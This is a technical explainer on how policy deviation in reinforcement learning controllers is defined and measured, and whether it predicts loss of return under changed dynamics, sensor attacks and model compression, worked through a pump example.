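In their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft, controllers with similar average costs had very different margins. They used the disk margin, a stricter measure that also allows for errors in timing. A disk margin of 1.01 means that the loop stays stable if the response is up to about 1 percent stronger or weaker than modelled. The optimal controller had a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.009. In 25 training runs without random factors, the learned controllers' costs were all between 0.0075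 and 0.0085, but their disk margins ranged from 1.013 to 1.31. The least robust of them could therefore tolerate a response only about 1 percent stronger than modelled, and the most robust could tolerate one about 30 percent stronger.

Both examples are small linear systems, chosen because the optimal controller was known to be fragile, so they don't show how common the problem is. Partial observation also contributes to the fragility, since a controller that sees the full state in the same kind of linear problem has provably good stability margins.

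## Policy deviation: which policies are compared, and by what distance

If wear raises the fast pump's chance of breaking, $p$, from 0.02 to 0.05, the controller's return falls by almost a fifth, but it still runs the pump fast. A controller that has no memory and observes the true state follows the same policy under any dynamics, so the state-by-state distance between its policies before and after the wear is 0.

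An engineer has to compare something else to get a deviation above 0, and researchers do so in at least four ways. The table applies all four to a controller that always runs fast, with the same wear (from $p = 0.02$ to $p = 0.05$) and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Comparison | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Best policy for the new pump and best policy for the worn pump | 1 |
| The controller's output for its old inputs and for its new inputs | 0 |
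| The speed commanded and the speed carried out | 0 |
| The states that a new pump visits and the states that a worn pump visits | 0.16 |

A reported policy deviation of 0.16 is therefore uninterpretable unless the paper says which of these it means.

### Retraining for the changed dynamics

An engineer can retrain the controller under the perturbed kernel $\hat P$, or solve the decision process again, and compare the old and new policies in each state:

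$$\Delta_{\text{retrain}}(s) = \mathrm{TV}\left(\pi^*_{P}(\cdot \mid s),\; \pi^*_{\hat P}(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

Here $\pi^*_P$ is the best policy for kernel $P$, and TV is total variation distance. This deviation shows whether the old policy is still the right one, which helps in deciding when to retrain. It does not describe the running controller, because nobody has retrained it yet.

For the pump, running fast and running slow are equally good when $1/(0.1 + 0.9p) = 8$, which gives $p = 1/36$, or about 0.0278.

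| $p$ | Best return | Best speed | Deviation from the best policy at $p = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0200 | 8.475 | Fast | 0 |
| 0.0277 | 8.004 | Fast | 0 |
| 0.0279 | 8.000 | Slow | 1 |
| 0.5000 | 8.000 | Slow | 1 |

The deviation stays at 0 while the best return falls by 0.47, then jumps to 1, its maximum, while the best return falls by a further 0.004. It stays at 1 however bad the wear gets. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) describes a similar case, in which an agent on a treadmill has the same best policy at most treadmill speeds, but that policy changes abruptly if the agent is barely faster than the treadmill and the treadmill speeds up.

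*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that changes in the reward have the same effect. The best achievable value of each action moves by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the change in reward, but the best policy can jump wherever two actions tie. With finitely many actions, a small enough change can break a tie but can't make a clearly inferior action the best one. The paper also proves that the jumps disappear if training adds a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation). The proofs cover changes in reward, not in dynamics, though the pump example shows that ties cause jumps in both cases.

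*Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) gives two conditions that rule out such jumps for policies that respond to the make-up of a large population. If one action is best by a clear margin, a small change does not alter the policy. If the policy is a softmax, it changes smoothly. A softmax gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the policy is.

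With $\tau = 0.1$ and the best achievable action values, a softmax controller runs the new pump fast 62 percent of the time and the worn pump 17 percent of the time, a deviation of 0.45. Raising $p$ from 0.0277 to 0.0279 now changes the policy by only 0.003. However, the softmax controller earns a return of 8.31 on the new pump instead of 8.47.

Retraining many times can also show how stable a policy is when data are limited. *MDPbiome*, a paper on steering communities of microbes, drew 1,000 plausible transition tables from distributions fitted to the observed counts and solved each one. If the pump's owner did this with 20 breakdowns in 1,000 fast steps, about 50 of the 1,000 tables would favour running slow. The average deviation in the working state would be 0.05, an uncertainty that solving only the best estimate would not reveal.

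### The same network with different inputs

A second policy can also come from feeding the same network a different input. If the true state is $s$ and the sensors report $\tilde s$, the deviation is

$$\Delta_{\text{input}}(s) = D\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\; \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\right)$$

where $D$ is any distance between distributions. This measures sensitivity to bad readings, and people who test controllers often search for the reading that makes it largest. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, do this for simulated cars, changing the readings only within a fixed limit. *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021) turns the question round with a score called CLEVER-Q, an estimate of how much noise the readings can contain before the network's preferred action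 could change.

A change in dynamics can produce this kind of deviation only if it reaches the controller's inputs. For a controller with memory it often does. Suppose the pump has a vibration sensor, and the controller runs slow if either of the last two readings was high. A new pump gives a high reading 5 percent of the time and a worn one 30 percent, whatever the speed. The controller then runs the new pump slow $1 - 0.95^2 = 10$ percent of the time and the worn pump $1 - 0.7^2 = 51$ percent of the time, so its behaviour in the working state has moved by 0.41. Its rule for turning readings into speeds is exactly the same. To measure this, the tester has to average over the histories $h$ that each kernel produces:

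$$\bar\pi_P(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\pi(a \mid h_t) \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The deviation is the distance between $\bar\pi_P$ and $\bar\pi_{\hat P}$. Here it is a sensible response, since a worn pump is better run slowly.

### Commanded and executed actions

A gust or a failing motor can make a machine do something other than what its controller commanded. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two decision processes in which an adversary interferes in this way. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the command $a$ with probability $\alpha$. In the noisy version, the machine always carries out a blend of the two:

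$$\text{Probabilistic: } (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\bar\pi \qquad\qquad \text{Noisy: } (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

The probabilistic version mixes policies, which resembles an occasional shove, while the noisy version mixes the actions themselves, which resembles a steady force such as extra weight. For example, a motor that delivers 70 percent of the commanded torque fits the noisy version with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\bar a = 0$.

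The size of the deviation depends heavily on which distance is used. Suppose the controller commands a torque of 10, the adversary chooses −20, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the noisy version, the motor always delivers 7. In the probabilistic version, it delivers 10 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The average difference between command and execution is 3 in both cases. But the total variation distance is 1 in the noisy version, where every action changes a little, and only 0.1 in the probabilistic version, where one action in ten is reversed.

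Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version is a robust decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set, in which rewards can change along with the dynamics. They also prove that some deterministic policy is optimal for it. In the noisy version, the best policy may have to be random. On a worn pump with $\alpha = 0.1$, the most harmful thing an adversary can do when the command is slow is run the pump fast a tenth of the time, which lowers the return from 8.00 to 7.85.

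Neither version can represent the wear itself. An adversary that can only choose between a new pump's two speeds can never make it break more than 2 percent of the time. Robustness to changed actions therefore covers only changes in dynamics that some other available action could have produced. In experiments by Tessler and colleagues, training against interference also made a robot robust to changes in its mass and raised its return even without any disturbance. But in the RRLS benchmark, the noisy version scored below plain TD3 on both minimum and mean return, so these benefits are not dependable.

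The same controller can also respond very differently to noise on its readings and noise on its commands. GS and colleagues ran a PPO controller that steered a simulated robot towards a goal, with 10,000 episodes at each setting. It failed or exceeded its safety budget in 10.6 percent of episodes without noise, 10.9 percent with noise of 0.05 on its commands and 25.5 percent with noise of 0.05 on its readings. The comparison is rough because equal settings are not equal physical disturbances. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, also found that controllers coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or dynamics.

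### States visited and trajectories

The last kind of comparison is between the behaviour that results from the controller and the machine together. One way to describe behaviour is by the discounted share of time spent in each state:

$$d^\pi_P(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi, P)$$

A new pump that always runs fast spends 0.847 of its discounted time working, and a worn one spends 0.690. The total variation distance between their discounted state distributions is 0.16, even though both pumps follow the same policy. This distance is useful when certain states matter in themselves, such as those near a cliff edge.

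*Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation* (2022) proves that if the dynamics stay fixed and the policy changes, these shares change by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest policy difference in any state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 9, so the bound is informative only if the policies differ by less than 0.11 in every state. The bound can also be very loose. If the controller starts running a new pump slow 5 percent of the time, the bound is 0.45 but the true change is 0.007.

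Comparing whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions, separates the two sources of change neatly. For two combinations of policy and kernel with the same starting state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between trajectories is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\sum_t \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

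When the policy is unchanged, the first term is 0. A new fast pump adds 0.0121 to the second term at each working step, over an average of 50 working steps, so the total is 0.61. Reporting this total as policy deviation would attribute a change in the pump to the policy.

### Actions, effects and returns

At the AAMAS conference in 2026, researchers proposed a family of metrics that includes both actions and their effects. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, compare two policies by the actions they choose, the next states they produce or the returns they earn. Each metric is an average over states,

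$$d(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\left[D\left(X_{\pi_1}(s),\, X_{\pi_2}(s)\right)\right]$$

where $X_\pi(s)$ is the distribution of actions, next states or returns from state $s$, and $p$ is a chosen distribution of states.

Policies with identical actions always have identical effects, but policies with different actions can also have identical effects. In one small test problem, 19,683 deterministic policies had only 81 different patterns of next-state effects, an average of 243 policies per pattern, and only 63 different sets of state values.

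In gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares, Zhang, Tang and colleagues raised the chance that a random action would replace the chosen one. The action metric did not change, while the next-state and return metrics shrank. Similarly, if the pump ignored its controller with probability $q$ and picked a speed at random, fast and slow policies would still differ by 1 in their actions, but by only $0.02(1-q)$ in their next states.

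These metrics compare two policies under the same dynamics. An engineer can also apply them to one policy under two kernels. For a working pump, with total variation for actions and next states and Wasserstein distance for returns, they give:

| What the metric compares | Fast and slow policies, new pump | Always fast, new and worn pump |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 | 0 |
| Next states | 0.02 | 0.03 |
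| Returns | 2.02 | 1.58 |

The 1.58 is simply the loss of expected return again, so reporting it next to the perturbed return would add no information.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also trained a network to turn a policy's parameters into a short vector, so that the distance between two vectors matches a chosen metric. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\lVert f(\pi_1) - f(\pi_2)\rVert_2 - \eta\, d(\pi_1,\pi_2)\big)^2\right]$$

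where $f$ is the network and $\eta$ sets the scale. Giving PPO these vectors to help it estimate values raised its returns, and vectors based on the return metric gave the highest average in five of six tasks. That supports their use in training. A learned distance is a riskier tool for certifying a controller, because the network may misjudge policies unlike those it trained on.

### Choosing a distance

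Many robot controllers draw each command from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state and whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. Suppose a disturbance shifts the mean command by 0.1 and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged.

| $\sigma$ | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Bhattacharyya | Euclidean distance between means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
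| 0.01 | 1.00 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.1 |

Bhattacharyya distance, $-\ln \int \sqrt{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(a)}\,da$, measures how much two policies overlap. It is 0 for identical policies and infinite for policies with no overlap. Controllers usually become less random during training, so the same physical shift can produce a Kullback–Leibler divergence ten thousand times larger late in training than early on. If engineers switch off the randomness before deployment, any shift gives an infinite divergence.

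The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a policy that always runs fast and one that runs fast half the time depends on their order. It is 0.69 if the expectation is taken under the first policy and infinite if it is taken under the second. Their total variation distance is 0.5 and their Bhattacharyya distance is 0.35 in either order.

Duan and colleagues report that searching for bad readings with Bhattacharyya distance lowered a controller's reward more than searching with Kullback–Leibler divergence or two other measures. This advantage is hard to attribute to the distance alone. If $\sigma$ is the same in every state, Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of Kullback–Leibler divergence, and their search would take the same steps with both because it uses only the sign of the gradient. So the advantage must come from a $\sigma$ that varies with the state, or from chance.

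Euclidean distance between commands avoids these problems and is the easiest to relate to a machine, but it depends on the units. For a car whose action is a speed and a steering angle, switching from radians to degrees multiplies the steering difference by about 57. Comparing only average commands can also hide a complete change in behavior. A policy that swerves left or right around an obstacle with equal probability has the same average steering angle as one that drives straight into it.

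### Which states count

Policy deviation combines per-state distances into one number, and the weights can determine the result. For example, when a pump is broken, both speeds earn nothing, so two solvers may choose different speeds. The weights on the working and broken states determine whether two policies that differ only when the pump is broken count as closer together than two that differ only when it works.

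| Weights | Differ only when working | Differ only when broken |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted time of a new pump run fast | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Same pump, 1,000 steps counted equally | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Discounted time of a pump run slow | 1 | 0 |
| Both states counted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum over states | 1 | 1 |

A fast pump is broken most of the time, so in a long test without discounting, the meaningless difference accounts for most of the measured policy deviation and the important one for almost none.

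Proofs usually take the maximum distance over states, since a guarantee has to hold in every state. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) does this and shows that, for its softmax policies, the maximum total variation (without the factor of one half) is at most twice the distance between the policies' parameters. Experimenters usually average over recorded states, as Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) do in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*.

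In a test of changed dynamics, the average deviation between two policies depends on whether the states were recorded in nominal or perturbed runs. Suppose the policies differ completely in one state, where a robot has started to slip, and agree everywhere else. If the robot spends one step in 1,000 in that state on a dry floor and one in five on a wet floor, the average deviation is 0.001 over the dry-floor runs and 0.2 over the wet-floor runs. The wet-floor average is the relevant one if the robot will be used on a wet floor, and reporting both takes little extra work.

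### How much deviation comes from retraining alone

Two controllers trained in the same way for the same dynamics can still behave differently. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much. They trained ten agents with each of eight algorithms on three Atari video games, changing only incidental things such as the random seed. They then took 30 states from the play of an eleventh agent and altered them, for example by removing a shelter in Space Invaders. Their score for the agents' agreement in a state is

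$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{\log_2 N}\left[H(\bar\pi) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(\pi_i)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $\bar\pi$ is the average of their action distributions, and $H$ is entropy in bits, a measure of unpredictability. The bracket is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if all the agents have the same policy.

Agents that scored well did not always agree on which actions to take. After ten million frames of Space Invaders, agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, played well but chose different actions from one another. Agents trained with Rainbow, a refinement of DQN, also played well but mostly agreed. Some barely trained agents agreed strongly because they all repeated one default action.

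With ten agents and only two actions, the bracket can't exceed 1 bit, so $R$ can't fall below 0.70, its value when the agents split evenly. For random policies, the published procedure draws one action from each agent, so ten identical agents that each toss a coin would score only about 0.72.

Schaul and colleagues found that one update of a typical Atari agent changed its preferred action in about 10 percent of states. They also surveyed more than 50 practitioners, whose median guess was that this much change would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 percent of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) attributes this to sharing one network across states, since an update on a small batch also changes the outputs for states outside it.

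Near-ties between actions make this worse. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of $H$ steps with two almost equally good actions at each. A learner that picks whichever action has the higher estimated value could return any of $2^H$ policies, or 1,024 for ten steps. To reduce this variation, the paper's method goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose estimated value is within a tolerance of the best. It draws the tolerance at random so that it rarely falls close to a real difference in value.

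For the pump, suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and slow comes first in the order. At $p = 0.02$, one slow step lowers the return by only 0.047, so the rule runs the pump slow. Because it does so at every step, the return falls by ten times as much, from 8.47 to 8.00. The rule still switches between speeds, but now at $p = 0.0123$. In 25 runs on each of three standard control tasks, Zhang, Chen and colleagues likewise found that larger tolerances gave steadier but lower scores.

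A simpler precaution is to train several controllers for each kernel and subtract the disagreement within each group. Suppose learners estimate $p$ from 1,000 fast steps and choose the better speed for their estimate. About 5 percent of them choose slow if the true $p$ is 0.02, and about 67 percent if it is 0.03. A learner trained at 0.02 then disagrees with one trained at 0.03 in 65 percent of pairs. But two learners disagree 10 percent of the time when both trained at 0.02, and 44 percent when both trained at 0.03. The average of those two figures, 27 percent, is the disagreement due to retraining. Subtracting it from 65 percent leaves 38 percentage points due to the change in dynamics.

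## Whether policy deviation predicts loss of return

A distance between policies is most useful if it predicts how much return the controller loses. A theorem relates this distance to the loss when the dynamics stay fixed, and widely used training algorithms rely on it. When the dynamics change, the theorem covers only the part of the loss that comes from the controller acting differently. That part is zero for a controller that has no memory and observes the true state.

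### From a small deviation to a small loss

The argument starts from an exact formula, the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the advantage of an action, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$. Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. For any two policies under the same kernel,

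$$R(\pi', P) - R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi', P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

We can prove the formula by adding $\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step $t$ of any run of the new policy $\pi'$. After discounting, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-V_\pi(s_0)$, where $V_\pi(s_0)$ is the old policy's value at the start. At each step, the expected sum of the reward and the added term is the advantage, which gives the formula.

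With $\gamma = 0.9$, always running a new pump slow loses ten times as much return as running it slow for a single step. This follows from the lemma, because a slow step has an advantage of $-0.047$ and a policy that always runs slow takes it for a discounted total of 10 steps.

Under the old policy, the advantages in any state average to zero. The new policy's average advantage there therefore depends only on how much probability it moves between actions:

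$$\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) A_\pi(s,a) = \sum_a \left[\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\right] Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the total variation distance between the policies is at most $\delta$ in every state. Two action values can differ by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the sum is at most $\delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. The discount weights add up to another $1/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

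$$\left|R(\pi', P) - R(\pi, P)\right| \le \frac{\delta\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This has almost the same form as the simulation lemma, with a change of policy in place of an error in the kernel.

### Trust regions

Training algorithms use this reasoning to decide how far to move a policy in one update. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that

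$$R(\pi', P) \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma \max|A_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \delta^2$$

Here $L_\pi(\pi')$ is a forecast of the new policy's return, based on the old policy's advantages and the states that the old policy visits. An algorithm can estimate it from runs it has already recorded. The forecast is correct to first order, so the penalty grows only with the square of $\delta$. Kakade and Langford had proved a similar bound for mixtures, in which the controller follows a new policy with some probability and the old one otherwise.

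The penalty keeps policy updates very small. Suppose training starts from a policy that always runs a new pump slow. Running it fast has an advantage of 0.056, so shifting a probability of $\delta$ from slow to fast raises the forecast by $0.56\delta$, while the penalty is $20.2\delta^2$. The guaranteed return is highest at $\delta = 0.014$, so after one update the controller would run the pump fast 1.4 percent of the time, although switching completely would raise its return by 0.47.

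Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that the return lost in such a step also has an upper bound, which depends on the divergence allowed. In training, both policies run on the same machine or simulator, so the assumption of fixed dynamics is reasonable.

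### How quickly the bound becomes empty

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. A policy deviation of $\delta = 0.01$ gives an upper bound of $0.01/0.01^2 = 100$ on the loss of return, so the bound does not rule out losing the entire return. In general, the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ reaches $1-\gamma$.

Some of this is slack in the proof, of the kind that Lobel and Parr found in the simulation lemma. Two policies that differ by at most $\delta$ can be run so that they pick the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step, for as long as their states agree. Counting losses only after the runs have split gives a tighter bound:

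$$\frac{\delta\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\left(1 - \gamma(1-\delta)\right)}$$

For the same numbers it is 50, and a real machine can lose that much return. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step until it receives a particular wrong command, which destroys it. A controller that never gives the command earns a return of 100, while one that deviates by giving it 1 percent of the time earns about 50.

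The same deviation causes a much smaller loss of return with the pump. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a controller that starts running a new pump slow 5 percent of the time loses 0.02, while a controller that gave the destructive command 5 percent of the time would lose 3.4 out of 10. The deviation is 0.05 in both cases. The losses differ only because the advantages differ, and a distance between policies does not take advantages into account.

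### False readings

A related bound covers sensor errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, let an adversary replace the true state $s$ in the controller's input with any state $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$ of similar ones. If $\tilde V_\pi$ is the value under the worst such adversary, then

$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max|r| \; \max_{s,\, \hat s \in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\right)$$

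*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) calls the difference in value for a single state the robustness gap. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the deviation by about 19,800. For rewards between 0 and 1, it therefore exceeds the largest possible gap once the deviation is above about 0.005. The multiplier is doubled to allow for negative rewards, and without the doubling the bound is nearly the same as the one for two fixed policies.

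The dynamics do not change in this setting, and Zhang and colleagues say that robust Markov decision processes are a better model for changes in mass or length. They used the bound to justify a training penalty on deviation under false readings. In tests on ten tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, the penalty made controllers considerably more robust to strong attacks on their inputs.

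A controller can also have a low deviation because it ignores its sensors. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an adversary misreports the state so that the normally optimal policy earns nothing. A policy that picks actions at random in every state still earns something, because its deviation under any false reading is 0.

### Large deviation with little loss, and the reverse

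When both the policy and the dynamics change, the total loss has two parts:

$$R(\pi, P) - R(\pi', \hat P) = \left[R(\pi, P) - R(\pi, \hat P)\right] + \left[R(\pi, \hat P) - R(\pi', \hat P)\right]$$

The first bracket is the return lost by keeping the old policy under the new dynamics, and the second is the effect of changing the policy. A bound based on policy deviation limits only the second bracket.

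Suppose wear raises the fast pump's chance of breaking, $p$, from 0.02 to 0.03. The best policy switches from always fast to always slow, a deviation of 1. But the old policy still returns 7.87 on the worn pump, only 0.13 less than the new policy's 8.00.

At $p = 0.05$, by contrast, an unchanged fast controller has a deviation of 0 but loses 19 percent of its return. The deviation between the best policies is still 1, as it was at $p = 0.03$, but the return lost by keeping the old policy instead of switching to the new best one has risen from 0.13 to 1.10.

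### Deviation that preserves return

Switching from fast to slow lowers the return by 0.47 on a new pump and raises it by 1.10 on a worn pump with $p = 0.05$. The distance between the two policies is 1 in both cases, so it can't show whether the return rises or falls. The lemma gives the correct sign only if the advantages are computed under the machine's current dynamics. With the new pump's advantages, it would give the wrong sign for the worn pump.

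A controller that deviates in response to wear can earn a higher return than one that does not. The controller with a vibration sensor runs slow after a high reading, and its behaviour changes by 0.41 when the pump wears. On the worn pump it returns 7.36, compared with 6.90 for a controller that always runs fast. On a new pump, occasional false alarms reduce its return by 0.04.

Grand-Clément gives an example with a larger effect. A controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state, which earns a reward of 1, and the other to a bad state, which earns 0. From either state the system then returns to the start. The action that leads to the good state stays the same for the whole run, but the controller is not told which one it is.

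As with the machine that could choose between two sites, the best fixed policy tosses a coin each time and so earns half the reward on average. At $\gamma = 0.9$ its robust return is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = 2.37$$

An adaptive policy tosses a coin only the first time. If it reaches the good state, it repeats that action forever, and if not, it switches to the other one. Its robust return is

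$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right) = 4.29$$

After the first choice, this policy always takes one action under the first kernel and always takes the other under the second, so its deviation is 1. The coin-tossing policy has a deviation of 0 but guarantees barely half as much return. Adaptive controllers for damaged robots also rely on changing their actions to suit the dynamics.

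The benefit depends on the dynamics not changing after the controller has learned about them. If an adversary could swap the two actions after the first round, the adaptive policy would choose the wrong action in every later round. Its worst-case return would be 0.45, while the coin-tossing policy would still earn 2.37.

### Attacks on a few important steps

Most of the experimental evidence comes from attacks on a controller's inputs, which change the policy's output but not the dynamics. In an early example, Lin, Hong and colleagues attacked controllers for five Atari games in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). They made tiny changes to the screen image to make the controller take the action it was normally least likely to take. They attacked only when the gap between the controller's highest and lowest action probabilities exceeded a threshold.

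On average, attacking 25 percent of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. In Pong, one attack just before the ball arrived made the controller miss it, while an attack when the ball was far away did not affect the score. Two attacks can therefore do the same damage even if one causes a much smaller average policy deviation over the game. The damage may have been equal partly because a Pong score cannot fall below −21.

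The gap in action probabilities is an imperfect guide to which steps matter. A controller that always runs the pump fast has the largest possible gap, 1, although a single slow step would reduce its return by only 0.047. The damage from a set of deviations can also depend on how they combine. Lin and colleagues chained attacks to steer a game towards a chosen state, and succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in three of the five games, over as many as 40 steps.

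The same problem affects the action certification rate, the share of steps at which a proof guarantees that no false reading within a set distance of the true one would change the controller's preferred action. A controller certified at 99 percent of 1,000 steps may still fail if the other ten include the moment before a crash. Another controller may have a low rate only because it often has two equally good actions. Oikarinen and colleagues, who developed the RADIAL-RL training method, proposed measuring worst-case reward instead. They approximate it with greedy worst-case reward, the reward collected when the controller takes, at each step, the action with the lowest estimated value among those an attacker could cause.

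Certification still has the advantage of not depending on the controller's own value estimates, which may be wrong. If every state the controller can reach is certified, false readings within the limit cannot change its return, a guarantee that a greedy search does not give. Neither measure covers changed dynamics. For example, a controller that always runs the pump fast has a certification rate of 100 percent but loses 19 percent of its return to wear.

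### Does pushing the policy further do more harm?

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, points out that reinforcement learning has no labels for correct actions. A changed action may be as good as the original, so only the return shows whether the change did harm. Korkmaz tested controllers on six Atari games, using random noise and noise of the same size directed toward the nearest point where the preferred action changes.

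Random noise lowered scores by 3 to 8 percent of the range between the normal score and the worst possible one. The aimed noise lowered them by 100 percent of that range in Pong and 88 percent in Road Runner, but only 4 percent in James Bond, the same as random noise. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the changed actions in James Bond were mostly harmless or the noise was too weak to change many of them.

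Duan and colleagues tested the link more directly by attacking simulated cars. Their attack searches for the false reading that moves the policy furthest in Bhattacharyya distance. The next table compares it with PGD, a standard attack that works from single sampled actions. Both attacks used 100 search steps and had the same limit on how far they could change the readings.

| Task | Reward, no attack | PGD | Distance-maximising attack |
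|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Drive in a circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.5 |
| Press buttons | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

The distance-maximising attack reduced the reward by 23, 21 and 41 percent, more than PGD did in every task. This is decent evidence that, with fixed dynamics, larger policy deviations tend to reduce reward more. But the tables list only rewards, not the distance each attack achieved, so we can't tell from them how closely deviation and loss of reward are related. The controllers were trained with TRPO, which limits how much the policy changes between updates, but this did not make them insensitive to false readings.

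A controller whose policy deviates little under one kind of input change may deviate more under another. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed Atari images in simple ways, such as blurring, rotating or shifting them. Shifting the image by one or two pixels in each direction reduced an ordinary Pong controller's score to −21. Controllers trained to resist adversarial noise, including ones trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, were more vulnerable than ordinary controllers to several of these changes.

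Small disturbances can also grow over a run. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures how quickly two nearly identical runs separate; the distance between them grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ per step, a difference of one millionth grows to 1 in about 140 steps. Young and Pugeault reported in 2024 that learned controllers for simulated robots can be chaotic, so that one tiny change to the state leads to a very different run, even when their total reward looks robust. In such cases neither the return nor a state-by-state policy distance would show that the robot's movements are unpredictable.

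### Language-model agents

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) applies the trust-region bound to language models that act by writing text commands. Companies often compress such models to make them cheaper to run, either by pruning (removing parts of the network) or by quantization (storing its weights less precisely). Compression changes the policy but not the environment, so the assumption of fixed dynamics holds.

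Wang and colleagues derive a condition under which a training update will probably improve the policy's return after a random perturbation to the network. Let $m$ be a lower bound on the average improvement over perturbations, $v$ a limit on its variance, and $\beta$ the acceptable chance that the update makes a perturbed policy worse. The condition is

$$m \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\, v}$$

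For $\beta = 0.05$, the guaranteed average improvement has to be 4.4 standard deviations. The policy distance in $m$ is measured between the perturbed policies before and after an update. It therefore limits the risk of a training step but does not predict how much compression will reduce return.

A small model (1.5 billion parameters) was trained to shop on a simulated website (WebShop) and do household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three seeds.

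| Task and training | Uncompressed | 20% of channels pruned | 6-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, ordinary | 57.0 | 2.3 | 45.2 |
| WebShop, new method | 60.0 | 12.4 | 55.7 |
| ALFWorld, ordinary | 87.6 | 41.7 | 87.0 |

The new method adds noise during training, with less on the most sensitive parts of the network. It helped, but the WebShop agent trained this way still lost about four-fifths of its successes after pruning. The same amount of pruning eliminated 96 percent of the ordinary agent's successes on WebShop and 52 percent on ALFWorld, so the size of a change to the network predicts the loss poorly. Wang and colleagues did not report how much compression changed the action probabilities, so these results do not test the bound.

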